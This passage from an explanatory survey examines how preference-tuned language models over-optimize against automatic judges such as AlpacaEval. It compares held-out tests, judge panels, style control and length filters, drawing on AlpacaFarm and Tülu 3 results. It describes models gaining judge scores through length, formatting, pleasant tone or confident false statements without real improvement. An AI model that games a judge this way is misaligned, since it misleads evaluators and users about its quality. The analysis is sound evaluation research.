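The record contains only parts of this comparison. Before hill-climbing began, *AlpacaFarm* compared the 805 instructions with 200 real requests from the Alpaca demo, using the same simulated judges for both. Across 11 systems, win rates on one set explained 97% of the variation in win rates on the other, so the choice of instructions mattered little at that time.

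Changing the judge has had a clearer effect. SimPO's lead over tuned DPO nearly disappeared when Llama 3 70B was the judge, which suggests that the judge's preferences may explain small differences between methods.

Some gains also shrink on harder prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Their best IPO model by LC win rate gained 15.1 points on AlpacaEval but 1.6 on Arena-Hard, and their best DPO model gained 9.5 and 4.3. Storm-7B's extra rounds of training showed a similar gap. The benchmarks use different scales, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but if they came only from matching the judge's taste, they would probably have carried over better.

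Leaked prompts are less of a worry on AlpacaEval than on tests with answer keys. Its instructions have no answers to memorize, so a leak helps mainly if the training data also contains answers that the judge likes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, compared training data with and without leaked test questions. The leaks inflated some scores, including those on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, but the model trained on the cleaned data did better on GSM8K, which had leaked completely. Selection on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions can still inflate a score. Picking the best of 16 equally good runs typically adds one to three points, far too little to explain gains of 20 points.

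### Held-out tests

Tests that developers don't look at until the end address Goodhart effects from choosing settings and checkpoints. The Tülu 3 project paired its development tests with unseen ones for the same skills. The table gives the change in score from the fine-tuned model to the final model, which was then trained with DPO and reinforcement learning.

| | 8B: development | 8B: unseen | 70B: development | 70B: unseen |
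|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Precise instructions | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, most or all of the improvement carried over to the unseen tests. In mathematics it mostly did not, and the 70B model gained more than nine points on the development test with no change in its unseen score. Absolute scores were also much lower on some unseen tests. The final 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval, which has 25 types of precise constraint, but 24.3 on a new version with 52 others. The new constraints may be harder, but Lambert and colleagues also found that some of their data choices had overfitted to IFEval.

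Tülu 3 leads Llama on AlpacaEval but trails it on HREF, AlpacaEval's unseen counterpart. The Tülu 3 paper's stage-by-stage comparison leaves out both benchmarks. HREF changes both the prompts and the judging, so it is unclear from the reversal which change mattered. A held-out test also works only until another group starts developing against it.

### Other judges and style control

Using several judges reduces errors that the judges don't share. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has an error variance of

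$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three judges cuts the error variance by 27%, and no number of judges can cut it by more than 40%. Language models and people both tend to favor longer answers and lists, so a panel would leave much of that bias in place. In *AlpacaFarm*, the panel of 13 simulated annotators agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt.

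A judge with no connection to the training labels is more useful, because using the same judge for labels and evaluation hid over-optimization in AlpacaFarm. Most of a judge's preferences can enter a model through those labels. Switching judges takes little extra work, since a group can keep its usual judge during development and use an unrelated one at the end.

Style control removes the effect of known features from the score. Arena-Hard v2, the 2025 successor to Arena-Hard, applies the same kind of adjustment to an automatic judge's verdicts that Chatbot Arena applies to human votes. The adjustment covers length and formatting, so it is broader than AlpacaEval's correction. It does not correct for a pleasant tone or confident false statements, and developers will still be rewarded for any habit that the regression leaves out. Controlling length during training is similarly limited. R-DPO's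 length penalty did not prevent over-optimization, and Rafailov and colleagues think the penalty might even worsen it.

### Length filters and checkable answers

Another option is to remove the bias from the preference pairs before training. Singhal and colleagues got shorter and better-liked answers by balancing the lengths in one of their three datasets. *Olmo 3* reports that length control in its DPO stage shortened answers but somewhat reduced performance.

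Part of that downside may come from losing useful pairs. When Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback by length, DPO on the full dataset averaged 52.8 on the five standard tests, almost two points more than DPO on only the pairs with longer winners. The full dataset is also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds of pair, but it suggests that a filter should balance them rather than discard those with longer winners.

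Tests with checkable answers are scored without a judge, so they can reveal harm that a judge misses. Tülu 3's largest model is an example of how these tests and judged ones can complement each other.

| Tülu 3 405B | AlpacaEval (LC) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 30.4 | 63.4 | 87.7 |
| After DPO | 49.8 | 59.9 | 85.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 51.4 | 67.3 | 86.7 |

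DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 19 points and lowered the mathematics score by 3.5. Rewarding correct answers then raised the mathematics score above its level before DPO, without lowering the AlpacaEval score.

Lambert and colleagues also ran SimPO's Gemma on three difficult tests while designing their unseen suite. It scored 51.8 on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), 35.7 on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 45.3 on DeepMind Mathematics, compared with 52.6, 35.5 and 45.9 for the original Gemma. As on the easier tests, knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed while the AlpacaEval score rose. These tests don't measure whether the model explains things better, which a judge is meant to assess.

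### The case for developing against a judge

Developers need some outside score because the training statistics are a poor guide. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or how accurately its implicit reward ranked preference pairs. Without a judge, developers would not know when to stop training. The AlpacaFarm team paid people $242 per model to judge outputs on the 805 instructions, about 24 times the price of an AlpacaEval 2 run.

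Researchers can also choose the right method using a flawed score. *AlpacaFarm* tested this by training and evaluating the same methods twice, once with simulated preferences and once with human ones. All scores are win rates against text-davinci-003.

| | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
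| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The rankings in the two columns differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. With four other models included, the rank correlation was 0.98. PPO improved on the starting model by about ten points in both columns, so a group that chose PPO based on the cheap simulation would have chosen correctly.

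The result supports choosing a method by simulation and then retraining it on human labels, as the AlpacaFarm team did. When people judged the PPO model trained on simulated labels, its win rate was 43%, slightly below the starting model's 44%, although it had gained ten points with simulated judges. Most groups that climbed AlpacaEval skipped the retraining and released the model they had trained on automatic labels.

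Even so, automatic labels can produce models that people like better. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt reached a 50% win rate with human judges, six points above the starting model. These labels were better for training because they were less noisy, but they hid over-optimization, so they were worse for deciding when to stop. AlpacaFarm therefore recommends the noisy annotators for comparing methods and the consistent GPT-4 prompt for training a model that people will use.
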